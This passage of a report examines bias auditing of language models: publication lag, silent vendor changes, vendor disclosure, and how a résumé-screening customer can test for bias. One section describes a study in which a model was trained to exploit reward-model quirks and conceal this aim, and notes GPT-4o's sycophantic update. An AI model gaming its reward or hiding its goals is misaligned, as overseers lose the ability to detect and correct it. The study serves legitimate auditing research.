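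Age is an imperfect measure because a researcher can choose a new but weak model. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, therefore measured the gap in capability, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. For each paper, they subtracted the tested model's score from that of the best model available at the time of testing. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It was growing by 4.07 points a year.

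The size of this gap is uncertain because fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a full year. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, it was 3.52. The median paper is behind the best models in every case, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

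They also estimated that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, not just the models tested. A customer who reads only the abstract could easily apply an old result to a new model.

### How quickly bias audits appear

None of these studies isolates bias audits. About three quarters of Gabashvili's publications concern health, and Gringras and Salahshoor chose medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Bin Tareaf and colleagues labelled which papers were about equity, but their main results don't give a separate lag for those papers. Nobody appears to have published a direct count for bias studies.

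Bias audits could well be faster than medical trials, because an audit that changes names in a prompt needs no patients and researchers can rerun it on a new model with little extra work. Trabelsi and colleagues, for example, added newer models to their study of pro-AI bias.

Two recent audits show how much the lag can vary. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed, 2026) was published in September 2026, and the newest model it tested was GPT-5, from August 2025. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 less than two weeks after its release on September 1, 2026, and was published in November. But the newest OpenAI model it tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, and by October 1, before the audit was published, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6 Sol as the replacement for some older models.

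### Biases that fade and biases that persist

A late study is still useful if newer models have the same bias. But position bias, where a model's answer depends on the order of the material in the prompt, has faded considerably. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models exam questions with four options. They put the right answer first in every question, then second, then third, then fourth, and compared the scores. With five worked examples in the prompt, the score varied by 56.9 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and by 2.2 for GPT-5.2.

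The bias almost disappeared when models used a thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. But the researchers tested this mode on only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and DeepSeek-V4 had little position bias in this test even without it. Position bias has also shrunk in long prompts. Earlier research found that GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. When Li and colleagues placed one relevant document among 20, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by no more than 2.7 points in any of four languages.

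A customer would still be wise to keep shuffling résumés. GPT-5.2's score on exam questions in Chinese varied by 20.8 points, even when the model was prompted to think step by step. Exam questions also have right answers that a model can reach by reasoning, while a comparison of two similar applicants may not. Huang and colleagues found large order effects in comparisons between two items, though in models from 2024.

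Racial bias in pain treatment seems to have faded too, at least in simple tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes that commercial models from 2023 repeated false beliefs about race, while the open models in its audit showed no measurable disparity. Other researchers have found bias in the same model families when the task was recruitment or deciding which patients to treat first. A hospital therefore can't assume that the good result on short, tightly structured questions about pain also holds for long clinical notes.

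In Facchini's audit, models from five vendors decided whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while only the founder's name and university changed. The same preferences appeared in all 16 runs over 13 months: founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received more than founders from the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology, and women received more than men. An investor might defend the preference for certain universities, since a degree could carry some information about a founder, but the preference for women is harder to justify.

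The preference for elite universities ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations, and its form could change between models. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and those it funded received €30,435 more than other funded founders. With DeepSeek-V4, a year later, the gap in funding rates was 33 points, while the gap in amounts among funded founders was €9,403. A customer who checked only the amounts would conclude that the bias had shrunk.

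Wyer and colleagues found that bias in OpenAI's models had changed form. They collected 450,000 continuations of prompts such as "Women can" from 15 models, starting with GPT-2. Groups of texts about sexual violence, most of them in response to prompts about women, had disappeared by GPT-4. GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote more positively in response to prompts about men, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 wrote more positively in response to prompts about women.

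With no added instructions, GPT-5 named breast cancer in 7% of the texts about men and in none of those about women. Wyer and colleagues treat this as a new harm to women, which three standard classifiers missed because the texts contained nothing offensive. That reading is debatable, because "Can men get breast cancer?" is a natural question to raise after "Men can", whereas few people need to ask it about women. The reversal in tone is better evidence that an old result can be wrong about the direction of a new model's bias, and the 2026 hiring audit found a similar reversal for race.

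A model's release date is a poor guide to its biases. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tested models on judicial decisions, found no significant correlation between release date and the number of biases, though it tested no models released after January 2025. Size is also a poor guide, because larger models generally had less position bias but, in the audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, more bias about names. A customer can use an old study to decide what to test, but not to estimate how large a bias is now or whom it favours.

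### Changes behind the same name

A study can go out of date even if the customer never chooses a new model. Customers request a model by name, and some names are aliases, which the vendor redirects to newer versions. On October 8, 2026, Google reported in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Facchini, the model's response gives no sign of such a switch. In tests five weeks apart, the preference for elite universities was 0.41 standard deviations in Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.61 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

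Customers can often avoid this by requesting a pinned version, whose weights are meant to stay the same. The vendor may still change the software and hardware around the weights. According to its documentation, OpenAI makes such changes a few times a year, and they can alter a model's output. Anthropic's promise to keep pinned versions unchanged does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

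Facchini tested whether a pinned model's biases stay the same by sending the same prompts to one version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, with 5,400 requests each time. The overall pattern of nine effects changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). The preference for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and founders with French names lost their advantage of 0.30 over those with white American names. A third test five weeks later gave results close to those of the second.

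This is reasonable evidence of a silent change, but it isn't conclusive. No single effect changed significantly in the stricter analysis, which allowed for the small number of names. There is also no record of which model produced the 2025 responses. Such results are hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same model name, and Facchini can't say whether the service changed or the result normally varies that much.

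### How long a model stays available

Vendors also withdraw models. Of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available from the same source a year later, and OpenAI has since scheduled its shutdown.

| Model | Days from release to shutdown | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 640 | 3 months |
| Mistral Large (2411) | About 560 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 504 | 6 months |
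| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 481 | 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, on the hosting service Together AI | 266 | Removal date only |

*Dates from Facchini and, for GPT-5.1, OpenAI. The GPT models shut down in 2027.*

At Gabashvili's median lag of 474 days, a study of Gemini 2.0 Flash would have appeared one week before that model's shutdown. A study of DeepSeek-V3.1 would have appeared about seven months after Together AI removed it, though other companies could still host it because its weights are public.

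The stated notice periods are not firm guarantees. OpenAI and Mistral both state six months' notice for generally available models, but they gave three months for GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large. Facchini takes these cases as evidence that vendors don't keep to their own policies, although OpenAI gave the full six months for GPT-5.1. Anthropic states a minimum of 60 days, and Google states no minimum for stable models. None of the public contracts that Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay unchanged.

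A vendor can remove a model from its own chatbot much sooner than from its API. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on February 13, with no change to the API at that time. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, more than a year before its API shutdown. An audit of GPT-5.1 published today could help a company whose product still uses that model, but ChatGPT's users would learn little from it about the model they now have.

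A shutdown can also undo a customer's own corrections, because OpenAI withdraws fine-tuned versions on the same date as their base model. If the company behind the résumé screener had fine-tuned the model to remove the penalty for foreign degrees, it would have to repeat the training and the tests on the replacement model, possibly before any outside study of the replacement had appeared.

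## What can vendors find that others cannot, and how much do they publish?

Vendors can test a model before anyone else uses it, study how millions of people use it, and trace a bias back through the weights and the training data. With a closed model, nobody else can do these things without the vendor's help. But much of vendors' published bias research needed no special access, and most vendors report little about bias when they release a model.

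### The argument from access

The case for vendors as the right party to look for bias rests on five claims:

- They can read the training data.
- They keep intermediate versions of the model, so they can find the stage of training at which a bias appeared.
- They can see what people use the model for.
- They can test a model before its release.
- They can correct a bias in the model itself, which changes it for every customer.

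OpenAI relied on something like this argument in 2020, when it promised its first customers research into bias. The first two claims hold only because vendors keep the material private. Gadhia and colleagues could follow OLMo 3's gender odds from one training stage to the next because its developer had published every stage. By contrast, Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. An outsider can't tell from that description whether the data contained more praise of domestic universities than of foreign ones.

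A vendor can also have the data and still miss the bias. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, for example, counting the men and women in the synthetic biographies would not have revealed the bias the biographies caused. To find a bias, somebody has to suspect it in particular, or notice odd behaviour that suggests where to look.

### Four teams and a hidden aim

Anthropic ran the most direct test of how much inside access helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

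The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models used in post-training, even where this made its answers worse for users. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and to avoid admitting that it did so. The model also exploited the remaining quirks, which had appeared only in the documents, and this suggested that it had learned a general aim rather than only a list of habits.

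Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the data, tried to trick the model into revealing the aim, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can label. The fourth team failed to find it because they could only send the model text and read the replies, as a customer does through an API.

This is good evidence that access helps, but one failed team is a small sample, and its members might have failed even with access. The other teams got the weights and the data together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The exercise was also easier than a search for a real bias, because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data contained documents describing the behaviour they were looking for. A real corpus has no document explaining that the model will take three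 points off an applicant with a foreign degree.

### What real conversations add

Vendors have a clearer advantage in seeing what people ask. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) examined how the chatbot's answers changed with the user's name. ChatGPT can learn a name when someone asks for help with an email, and may remember it in later conversations. The study compared answers to the same request under names associated with different genders, races and ethnicities. It covered six models and 66 tasks in nine domains, and drew on millions of real requests.

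To protect users' privacy, the researchers had GPT-4o read the conversations and report only general patterns to them. They also had it judge whether the difference between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype, without showing it the names. The answers were equally accurate for all groups. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. They were most common when users asked for a story.

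An effect that rare takes a lot of data to find. If one answer in 1,000 contains a stereotype, the number of answers a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing even one is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

Repeating this for each of the 66 tasks takes about 200,000 answers. An outsider with a budget could generate that many, but would have to guess what people ask for and how often. Public collections of chats help a little, and OpenAI used one to compare GPT-4o's judgements with those of human raters. It also published the instructions it used so outsiders could run similar experiments.

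The 0.1% figure is less certain than the study's size suggests. GPT-4o agreed with the human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, but wrongly flagging just one harmless answer in 1,000 would produce as many errors as there were stereotypes. OpenAI tried to exclude differences due to chance, but that would not remove a consistent error in GPT-4o's judgement. Agreement was lower on race and ethnicity. GPT-4o may have found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes because there were fewer, or because it was worse at recognising them. The study also dealt mainly with English, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

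OpenAI studied what it calls first-person fairness, meaning how a chatbot treats the person using it. The hotel chain's résumé screener involves third-person fairness, because the applicant never talks to the model. OpenAI can learn a great deal about first-person fairness from its own chatbot, but much less about third-person fairness, which arises inside customers' products.

### Studies that needed no special access

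Other well-known vendor studies could have come from a university. In 2023, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, which is closer to the screener's case. They used a language model to write 70 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They then varied the person's age, gender and race, giving 135 combinations and 9,450 prompts. In a second version, they used names to suggest race and gender instead of stating them.

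For each group, they compared the odds that Claude 2 would say yes with the odds for a 60-year-old white man:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{1-p_{\text{group}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{baseline}}}{1-p_{\text{baseline}}}$$

For example, if the model approved the baseline person with a probability of 80% and a member of another group with 85%, the score would be about 0.35. Without any correction, Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured people over 60. Telling the model in the prompt that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to ignore demographic details, greatly reduced the differences. Anthropic published the prompts, and anyone with API access could have run the same test or used the same corrections.

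In late 2025 both companies published tests of political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports on six models, including competitors'. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make similar requests from opposing sides, such as asking for an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model judges whether the two responses are equally thorough and engaged. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

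Anthropic used its own model as the judge, which invites suspicion, so it also had GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of responses even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. Anthropic could also read the probabilities behind Claude's grades but not those behind GPT-5's, because a vendor has no more access to a competitor's model than any other outsider does. The two sets of grades were therefore not fully comparable.

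OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, used about 500 prompts. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* reports that the prompts covered about 100 topics, each worded from five political perspectives, and that a language model scored every answer on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's charged language, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. Only this estimate depended on the company's access to users' conversations.

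The two tests measure different things. A model that refused to write either of two opposing essays could be even-handed by Anthropic's main measure, so Anthropic counts refusals separately. OpenAI's test would penalise each unjustified refusal. Customers can't directly compare the two sets of results, and outside researchers have asked for independent replication of OpenAI's.

### Searching for biases nobody has named

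All of these studies began with a bias somebody already suspected. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried to generate such suspicions automatically. They studied models that judge which of two answers is better, much as a résumé screener might choose between two applicants.

The search starts with a list of seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A second, larger model (the teacher) rewrites wrong answers to appeal to one of these biases, and the judge picks between the rewritten wrong answer and the right one. When the judge picks the wrong answer, it has to explain its choice and then explain that explanation in more depth. The teacher reads these explanations for signs of further biases, merges similar ones, and proposes new ones. To check a proposed bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a different dataset to appeal to it, and the researchers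 see whether the judge makes more mistakes than before. Biases that lead to more mistakes join the list, and the search runs again, up to four times.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven open models. They included a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information and a preference for answers that repeat the source text exactly. Within one family of Qwen models, the number fell as the models got larger, from 48 at 1.5 billion weights to 27 at 7 billion and 19 at 14 billion. The rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

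The counts are probably too high. A proposed bias passed if the error rate rose at all, and a rewrite with no real effect would raise it almost half the time. Chance is less likely to explain the average rise of 6.9 points, but that figure is also inflated because it includes only the rewrites that raised the error rate. Lai and colleagues checked that the effect didn't come from longer answers or from accidentally changing a wrong answer into a right one.

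This method needs only the judge's choices and explanations, so in principle an outsider could use it on a closed model. Lai and colleagues didn't, because running the full search through an API would have cost too much. A vendor pays far less to run its own model, so its advantage here is mainly cost. A vendor can also act on the results. When the researchers trained the judges on preference data made from the biases they had found, the judges became less biased.

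The harder limit is that the search requires questions with known right answers. The researchers checked their results on mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge. In hiring, nobody knows which of two applicants for a hotel receptionist job would have done better. A search would instead have to test whether the model's decision changes when an irrelevant detail does, and somebody would still have to decide which details are irrelevant.

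### Testing early and correcting the model

Only a vendor, or someone it invites, can test a model before release. Outside studies typically appear more than a year after release, so early access may be the vendor's most valuable advantage. It helps less if the company is in a hurry. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days. Early access also didn't stop OpenAI from releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

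The same episode supports the claim about correction, because OpenAI could restore the old model for everybody and no customer could. But restoring an old model is much easier than removing one bias without changing the rest of the model. When Arzaghi and colleagues removed most of the measured stereotypes from small models, the products built on them usually became only slightly fairer. A correction can also bias products in the opposite direction if customers had already compensated for the old bias.

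### What the newest system cards report

Customers would expect to find a vendor's results on bias in its system card. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights, includes three tests in its section on bias and integrity.

On BBQ, the questions about two people from different groups, Mythos 5.1 correctly answered 100% of the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of those where the text gave the answer. Its stereotype score was 0.03% on the ambiguous questions and −0.91% on the answerable ones. The small negative score means it was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would have confirmed a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 got only 72.4% of the answerable questions right. These are good results on bias in the usual sense, but a résumé screener that answered "cannot be determined" when the résumé plainly gave the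 answer would still be making a mistake.

The political test is the one from 2025. Without added instructions, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 in its own chatbot, where the model has standing instructions to treat political views even-handedly. Customers who use the API write their own instructions, so neither set of results applies exactly to their products.

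The third test, on elections, mostly measures whether the model helps with misuse, such as deceptive messages about polling places. It doesn't test for bias as this report uses the term.

The card that Anthropic published in June 2026 lists the same three tests. Repeating them lets readers roughly compare one model with the next, though Anthropic sometimes updates the tests. It also leaves the same gaps. None of the tests involves ranking applicants or comparing a text in two dialects, and a penalty for foreign degrees would not affect any of the scores.

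OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra begins with the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, which has grown enough to require stronger protections. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to the card's alignment section that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. The same caution applies to a score of 100% on BBQ.

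### How much vendors report at release

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of what vendors publish. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A report got 0 for a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them.

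Developers' own reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. For bias, a statistical model that allowed for differences between companies and countries gave a log-odds ratio of −3.71. The odds of reaching any given level of detail were therefore about 41 times as high for an outside evaluation as for a developer's report ($e^{3.71} \approx 41$).

The comparison makes developers look worse than it should. Reuel and colleagues found outside papers by searching for each subject, so the papers they found on bias had all tested for it. They included developers' reports because a model had been released, and gave a report zero for bias if it didn't mention the subject. The gap shows that detailed information about bias comes mostly from outsiders. It doesn't show that an outsider testing a given model would score 41 times higher, or that the outside tests were sounder, since the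 researchers scored detail and not quality. The 2026 conference version of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* increased the number of outside sources to 248 and reached the same conclusion.

Reporting on bias has also declined at some of the largest companies:

| Model | Release | Detail on bias (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama 2 | July 2023 | 3 |
| Meta Llama 3 | April 2024 | 1 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 0 |
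| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | 1 |
| Google PaLM 2 | May 2023 | 3 |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | March 2024 | 3 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | 0 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | July 2025 | 1 |

*Scores from Reuel and colleagues, for reports issued at release.*

Across all developers, the average for bias reporting was 0.94 in the first quarter of 2024 and 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 1.09 in the third quarter, the highest since early 2023, but that quarter had only 11 models, so a few careful companies could have produced the rise. When each quarter is weighted by its number of models, the average fell from 0.87 in 2023 to 0.58 in 2024, then stayed about the same, at 0.57, in the first three quarters of 2025.

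The scores leave out anything a company published later, such as OpenAI's study of names. They also vary widely between companies. The average bias score across all of a company's releases in the sample was 1.83 for Cohere, 1.80 for Google, 1.47 for OpenAI, 1.22 for Anthropic and 0.27 for Mistral. A customer choosing a model could therefore learn something from its vendor's record, though a detailed report on one model doesn't guarantee a detailed report on the next.

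### Reasons not to look, or not to tell

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who work for model developers, in September 2025. One from a for-profit company said that bias got reasonable attention but wasn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same person said companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another interviewee gave a less cynical reason: bias depends so much on context that no test exists for some kinds. That person also thought companies understood the reputational risk of toxic output better than that of bias. The interviews were few and anonymous, so they illustrate possible motives but can't show how common each is.

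The main objection to relying on vendors is that they have motives not to look for bias. A vendor that finds a bias has to pay to correct it, may lose sales if it publishes the finding, and may create evidence for a lawsuit. A vendor that doesn't look avoids all three, at least for a while. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, put it more bluntly at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024): "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

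Vendors now also automate part of the grading. OpenAI used GPT-4o to judge ChatGPT, and Anthropic uses Claude to judge Claude on politics. According to thezvi, most of the results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 came from Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Such tests may miss a bias that the judge shares with the model it is judging. This is a realistic worry because Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from the language models they come from.

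Vendors sometimes publish results that embarrass them. OpenAI wrote a detailed account of its sycophancy failure, and Anthropic published a table in which two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. But the sycophancy was already public knowledge, and a score of 95% does little harm to a company's sales. Fox News described OpenAI's political test as part of a broader push to reassure users. A more impressive disclosure would reveal a serious bias that no outsider had noticed and that made the vendor's current product look bad.

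Not all outside evaluators are independent. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced who ran the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or just over two per card. The same few outside organisations appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The count covers every kind of evaluation, including tests for weapons and hacking, so it doesn't give the share of bias tests that came from outside.

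### Letting outsiders in

Outside researchers may have more motive than vendors to look for bias, so one option is to give them more access to models. Testing a closed model carries some risk for them, because the vendor's terms of use may forbid the prompts they need, and the vendor can close their accounts or sue. A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take these steps against people who test in good faith. At the workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing law covers security testing of software, and argued that it should also explicitly cover research on problems such as bias and discrimination. Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, also named the lack of protection against retaliation as an obstacle.

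A safe harbour would make it safer to run a large test through an API, like the one on foreign degrees, but it wouldn't give researchers the weights, the training data or unreleased models. They need an invitation from the vendor to examine those. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad told the workshop that the company already asks outside experts to probe its models and commissions specialist assessments, but that nobody has clearly defined which evaluators to trust on which subjects. Invited testers also depend on the vendor for future invitations.

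Outsiders who find a bias need somewhere to report it. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that his procedure for flaws in AI models was to write a paper and post it online. Researchers in software security follow established rules about whom to tell and when. It is less clear whom to tell about a flaw in a language model, because the flaw affects every company that uses the model through the API. Someone who discovered the penalty for foreign degrees could tell the vendor, the software company or the hotel chain, and each might assume that another would deal with it.

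Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a lead author on the survey with Reuel, presented a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure. It includes fuller model cards, automatic checks of reported flaws, and a procedure for settling disputes about whether something is a flaw. That procedure matters more for bias than for security, because a vendor can hardly deny that a stolen password is a problem but could argue that a preference for certain universities reflects real differences between applicants.

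Shared standards would make published results easier to compare. Some of the developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted standard templates and better automated tools, and one from a non-profit thought legislation was what was missing. Another interviewee wanted governments to work with technical experts from outside the companies, so that the companies wouldn't write their own rules. But if the standard were a fixed list of tests, vendors would learn to do well on it, as they have on BBQ. The tests would show when a vendor hadn't looked for a known bias, but to find an unknown one, someone would still have to run a test that wasn't on the list.

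## How far can customers find and correct an inherited bias themselves?

A customer can often find a bias it already suspects, because it can run its own product thousands of times and compare the results. Correcting the bias is harder. Instructions to be fair work in some prompts and fail in others, and a more reliable method needs the model's weights, which most customers don't have.

### Why the customer might be the right party

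Bias depends on context, which the customer knows. The company behind the résumé screener wrote the instructions, chose the documents that go into the prompt and decided how to use the score. It can also ask the hotel chain which differences between applicants matter. A second language may be a real qualification for a receptionist, but a vendor testing for favouritism between language groups could count a preference for bilingual applicants as a bias.

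The size of a bias also depends on the task the model is given. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills in both versions. Every model's average salary estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. When the models listed suitable jobs, the lists for the male versions included only slightly more management jobs. A vendor's test of job recommendations would therefore reveal little about bias in a product that sets salaries, and the vendor can't test every product itself.

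This is a good argument for testing the finished product. Whether customers can test it well and correct any bias they find depends on the case.

### Choosing what to change

Suppose the software company suspects that its screener marks down foreign degrees. It makes two copies of each résumé and changes only the university. Swapping a famous domestic university for an obscure foreign one would change prestige as well as country, so the company needs many universities on each side, matched for reputation. Researchers take similar care with names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination of race and gender, and gives men and women of the same racial group the same surname.

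Changing several clues to gender at once makes a test more realistic but its result harder to interpret. The résumés in the salary experiment differed in name, title and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues then tested 300 résumés in which the male and female versions had the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap between the male and female estimates, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. A customer who saw only the total gap might delete the names and leave much of it in place.

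The model also has to recognise the clue. In a check on some of the résumés, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. If a bias test with these résumés found no bias against Native Americans, the reason might be that the models missed the clue.

Testing with altered copies also reveals only biases that somebody already suspects. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that models favour female and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones. A customer who tested only for race and gender bias would miss that penalty.

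### Running the real product

The company should send both copies through the product with the real instructions, job description and retrieved documents. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports a similar test at Observe.AI, which makes software for call centres. The researchers had 18 models judge call-centre workers from 3,000 real transcripts, then changed details such as the worker's name or manner of speaking. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the yes-or-no judgements changed. Adding information about the worker's past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of judgements, and a test that used only the transcripts would have missed this.

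These rates count changes in either direction, and a model may also change its answer when the prompt stays the same. A customer can measure how often that happens by sending some prompts twice, as Keita and colleagues did.

It also matters whether the product scores applicants or compares them. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on résumés without names, adding languages, hobbies and other personal details associated with ethnic groups in Singapore. On a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is worst, the models averaged 0.20 when they compared versions of a résumé with and without these details, and 0.70 when they scored each résumé separately. The scoring test was much stricter, because all 41 versions of a résumé had to tie for the top score. Still, small score differences can decide who makes a shortlist, so the company should test its screener by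 having it score and rank résumés, as it does in the product.

A small company may not have enough real résumés to test for bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes how the staffing company ManpowerGroup uses language models to write them. One step produces neutral résumés, and another adds a single clue to each. When adding the clue, the model may also change how qualified the candidate seems. Yashwant and colleagues recommend using different model families to write and score the résumés, since a model may favour its own style. They also include unqualified candidates, to catch bias in favour of someone the product should reject.

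### Counting the pairs

A copy passes if its score would put it in the top 100 of a real pool of 400 applicants, and only pairs with one pass and one fail count towards the gap. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo approved only the white name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is the gap of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a difference:

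$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of pairs that changed in each direction. Suppose the software company runs 1,200 pairs, about enough to detect a two-point gap if the screener is fairly consistent. If 48 résumés pass only with the domestic university and 24 only with the foreign one, the result is $23^2/72$, or about 7.3. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the company would have good evidence of a bias.

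A single measure can miss a problem, but using many will produce false alarms. Yashwant and colleagues applied nine measures to ten sets of résumés. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within tolerance for every clue they added to the résumés, but changes in rank and in the quality of the ranking gave borderline results. One borderline result came from the neutral résumés, so an added clue can't have caused it.

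The company has to repeat the test when the model changes. The same audit found a gap of 0.61 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini and no significant gap in GPT-5.4-mini, so a correction made for GPT-3.5-turbo would soon have been wrong. Vendors sometimes change a service without changing the model's name, so the company should also repeat the test on a schedule.

### Monitoring real applicants

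Monitoring who gets shortlisted could reveal biases that nobody thought to test for, but pooling the data across jobs can hide them, because a high selection rate in one job offsets a low one in another. The four-fifths rule, a common American standard, flags a group whose selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. According to Fortune (2026), the hiring software company Pymetrics had measured bias by pooling applicants across all employers and jobs. A Stanford-led team analysed its 1,746 positions separately and found that the selection rate for Black applicants fell below the threshold in 10.62% of them. Stanford HAI describes the adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants as significant.

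Looking at one job at a time can instead make an unbiased screener look biased. If half of the hotel chain's 400 applicants had foreign degrees and the screener treated everyone alike, the foreign-degree group's selection rate would still fall below four fifths of the other group's in about one job in ten, by chance. The chain would need to check whether the gap recurs in similar jobs.

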